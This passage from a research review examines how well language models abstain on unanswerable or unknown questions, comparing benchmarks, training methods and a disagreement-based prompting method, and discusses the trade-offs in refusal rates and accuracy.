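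This suggests a stricter test for training methods than comparing them with random refusal. When a cautious prompt makes the original model refuse as often as the trained model, the trained model should lose fewer correct answers.

A model's index was more closely related to which company made it than to its size. Both Claude models scored well relative to their accuracy, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored worse than their accuracy would predict. Pan and colleagues attribute such differences to training, but they did not test any model before and after abstention training. Companies also disclose too little about how they train commercial models for readers to tell whether they used a know-or-not decision, so the results can't be credited to that method.

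### Questions with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer.

The best models abstained on nearly every question in one set of known unknowns, but hardly ever on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average abstention rate.

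Most of these questions don't test what a model remembers. For example, nobody can calculate the dog's dose without knowing its weight, however much they know about prednisone. A model could therefore do well on closed-book questions and badly on these, or the reverse. The test closest to a closed-book one used questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. In that test, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less often when they should have.

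An instruction describing when to abstain raised the abstention rate without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. High precision doesn't show that few correct answers were lost, because it also depends on how many questions in the set have no answer. The scoring is also lenient, since a response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. The small Llama model that judged the responses agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

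### The effect of training models to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

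They also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined during reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The decline agrees with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose models stopped abstaining when only correct answers earned a reward.

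Two pairs of models are a small sample, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also notes, but later studies suggest the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found that the reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap also grows when a model gets better at answering and its abstention stays the same.

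*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions to a robot, each paired with an image. The six models in its main comparison abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that mentioned an object missing from the image, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. These failures involve judging what an image shows, so they are indirect evidence about closed-book questions.

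Reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention. TruthRL's models reasoned before every answer and still abstained often, because their reward scored abstaining above a wrong answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. If that is right, training them to express what they detect may be enough to make them abstain on some problems.

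### Facts newer than the model and its documents

A model that answers from documents may also use what it remembers, so it should abstain only if neither source contains the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this with the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. They gave 27 models access to wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about later additions. They also asked the 300 questions without any documents, to check whether a model had already seen the answers in training.

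One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides, an item the game's wiki first described in July 2025. A good response is that the supplied text mentions only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Llama 3.3 70B, given no documents, invented a value of 8 (the true value is 4). Qwen3 32B replied that the item doesn't exist and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item can exist even if old documents don't mention it.

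The test covered 40 combinations of model and setting, because some models can run with or without reasoning. In 38 of the 40, models admitted ignorance more often after a single search for relevant passages than with no documents. Letting them request further searches made them admit ignorance less often in 30 of the 40, while answer accuracy hardly changed (68.5% and 69.3%). The extra passages may make a model more likely to answer even when they don't contain the missing fact. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at admitting ignorance.

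Without documents, reasoning lowered the rate of admitted ignorance for 8 of the 13 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it for none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, such as "that item doesn't exist." The result changes if these denials also count as abstentions, but the strict count, which excludes them, seems right here because they present a false statement as fact.

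### Questions that an image can't answer

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used images instead of documents. They asked 900 questions about 176 images, and none of the questions could be answered from its image. They tested three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training on 10,000 examples. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and two methods related to DPO, ORPO and SimPO. The table shows how often each model refused when the prompt had no instruction about refusing.

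| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had large effects on all three models, but some replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. These were up to a third of InternVL3-2B's replies after ORPO and 31% after supervised fine-tuning. Even if the table counts all of that 31% as refusals, at least 57% of the model's replies after supervised fine-tuning were refusals with no attempted answer, about four times the original rate. The improvement is therefore real, but smaller than the table shows.

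These figures can't show whether the models learned to judge the evidence, because refusal was the right response to every question in the test. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Suresh and colleagues also asked each model to explain what was in each of the 176 images, and no model refused. But a request for a description is easy to distinguish from a specific question, so a model could have learned to describe images and refuse questions about them. A better check would use answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones, as SQuAD 2.0 did for text. Scores on a general test of image questions did not change measurably, which is some evidence against blanket refusal.

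Instructing the untrained models to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for both InternVL models and raised them by 15 points for Qwen. Developers who compare training with an instruction in only one position may therefore credit training with an advantage that a better prompt would remove.

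### Comparing two attempts at an answer

A developer can also make a model abstain without training it. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a direct answer and then for one worked out through a series of simpler questions. If the two answers conflict, the system replies "I don't know". They call this disagreement-based abstention.

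The method has the model attempt the question twice, once directly and once by breaking it into parts. Unlike Shapiro's two steps, it never asks the model whether it knows the answer. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the model lists the founding members, names their capitals, and then picks the northernmost. A model that remembers the facts should reach the same answer either way, whereas two guesses are more likely to differ.

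They tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six sets, all of which require combining several facts. In one version, the model gets all the sub-questions together and answers them in a single response. In the other, it answers each in a separate call. The published accuracy and agreement rates for the first version give these approximate counts per 100 questions:

| | Correct and wrong if it answers everything | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct and wrong with random refusal |
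|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 54 and 46 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 35 and 30 |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 65 and 35 | 60 | 21 | 18 | 53 and 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mintaka | 62 and 38 | 51 | 9 | 41 | 37 and 23 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bamboogle | 12 and 88 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 2 and 16 |

The method beats random refusal in every row. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, it avoids 26 wrong answers and loses 9 correct ones, while random refusal would avoid 16 and lose 19.

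Madhwal and colleagues also report F1 scores for detecting wrong answers, but these can mislead when a model is usually wrong. Qwen3 8B has an F1 score of 0.93 on Bamboogle, and a system that refused every question would score about the same. AUROC avoids this problem because refusing every question scores 0.5. Qwen3 8B's AUROC on Bamboogle is 0.82, and GPT-5.1's ranges from 0.65 to 0.81 across the six sets. GPT-5.1's two highest AUROC scores, for Bamboogle and HotpotQA, don't fit the published agreement rates and may be too high.

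Two methods that need less computation were less reliable with GPT-5.1. Asking the model whether it is sure after it answers gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.74. The other method, which is closer to having the model decide whether it knows the answer, scored 0.56 to 0.71. It puts 15 solved examples in the prompt, including four questions the tested model got wrong, with "I don't know" as their answer. A few examples are evidently a weak way to show a model what it knows, though fine-tuning on thousands might work better.

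Disagreement-based abstention uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer if the model answers the sub-questions together and 5.9 times as many if it answers them separately, while asking "Are you sure?" uses 1.3 times as many. A trained one-pass model may need just one extra token for its decision, but the developer first has to pay for labelling and training.

The method's reliance on sub-questions is another limitation. People checked every set in this experiment, but a system in ordinary use would have to write its own. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote adequate sub-questions in most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, but weaker models often struggled. The method is also less suited to simple questions, such as where a person was born, because they can't be broken into easier parts.

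Madhwal and colleagues did not compare their method with a model trained to abstain. The natural comparison would test both methods on the same questions, starting from the same original model, and count how many correct answers each loses per error it prevents. Until someone does this, disagreement-based abstention is a sensible option for developers who can't train the model or need only occasional answers. For a service that handles many simple questions, a model trained to abstain would be far cheaper to run.

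### False beliefs that survive both attempts

If a model has learned something false, it can give the same wrong answer in both attempts, and comparing the attempts won't reveal the error. This explains the weak result for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the comparison missed about 21 of 35 wrong answers. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better on that set, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.67 for the comparison. Abstaining when either method indicated doubt gave 0.81. Asking can therefore catch some errors that the model repeats, but neither method can catch an error that the model both repeats and confirms when asked.

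Training may have an advantage on consistent errors, because checking against a reference answer marks a question as unknown even if the model always gives the same wrong answer. The trained model might then abstain on that question. To abstain on a different false belief, it would need an internal sign that distinguishes false beliefs from true ones, and familiarity with the topic would not provide one. The independent tests do not report results for consistent errors separately, so they do not show whether training helps with them.

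### Long answers

A single yes or no suits a question with one short answer, and Pan and colleagues restrict their index to such questions. A biography might contain 20 separate claims. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about each, and the chances are independent, it will get two claims wrong on average and have only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting the whole biography right.

Neither decision works well for a biography with 18 true claims and two confident fabrications. Answering Yes gives the reader the fabrications along with the true claims, and answering No withholds them all. For an even chance of an error-free biography, each of the 20 claims would need to be about 97% likely to be true.

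ConfQA has the same difficulty. It declined some biographies entirely and still got fewer than half of the claims right in those it wrote. Deciding claim by claim would be more useful, because the model could then state a person's profession and say that it doesn't know the date of birth. Wu and colleagues' method, which removes uncertain claims from training responses, comes closer to this than a single decision at the start.

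Evaluators would also have to score each claim separately. Under Kirichenko and colleagues' rules, a response can count as an abstention if it declines only part of a question, even if another part contains a fabrication. The image study counts mixing a refusal with an answer as a fault, which is reasonable when the image can't answer the question. In a biography, though, the best response often mixes the two, so an evaluator has to check which claims the model made and which it left out.
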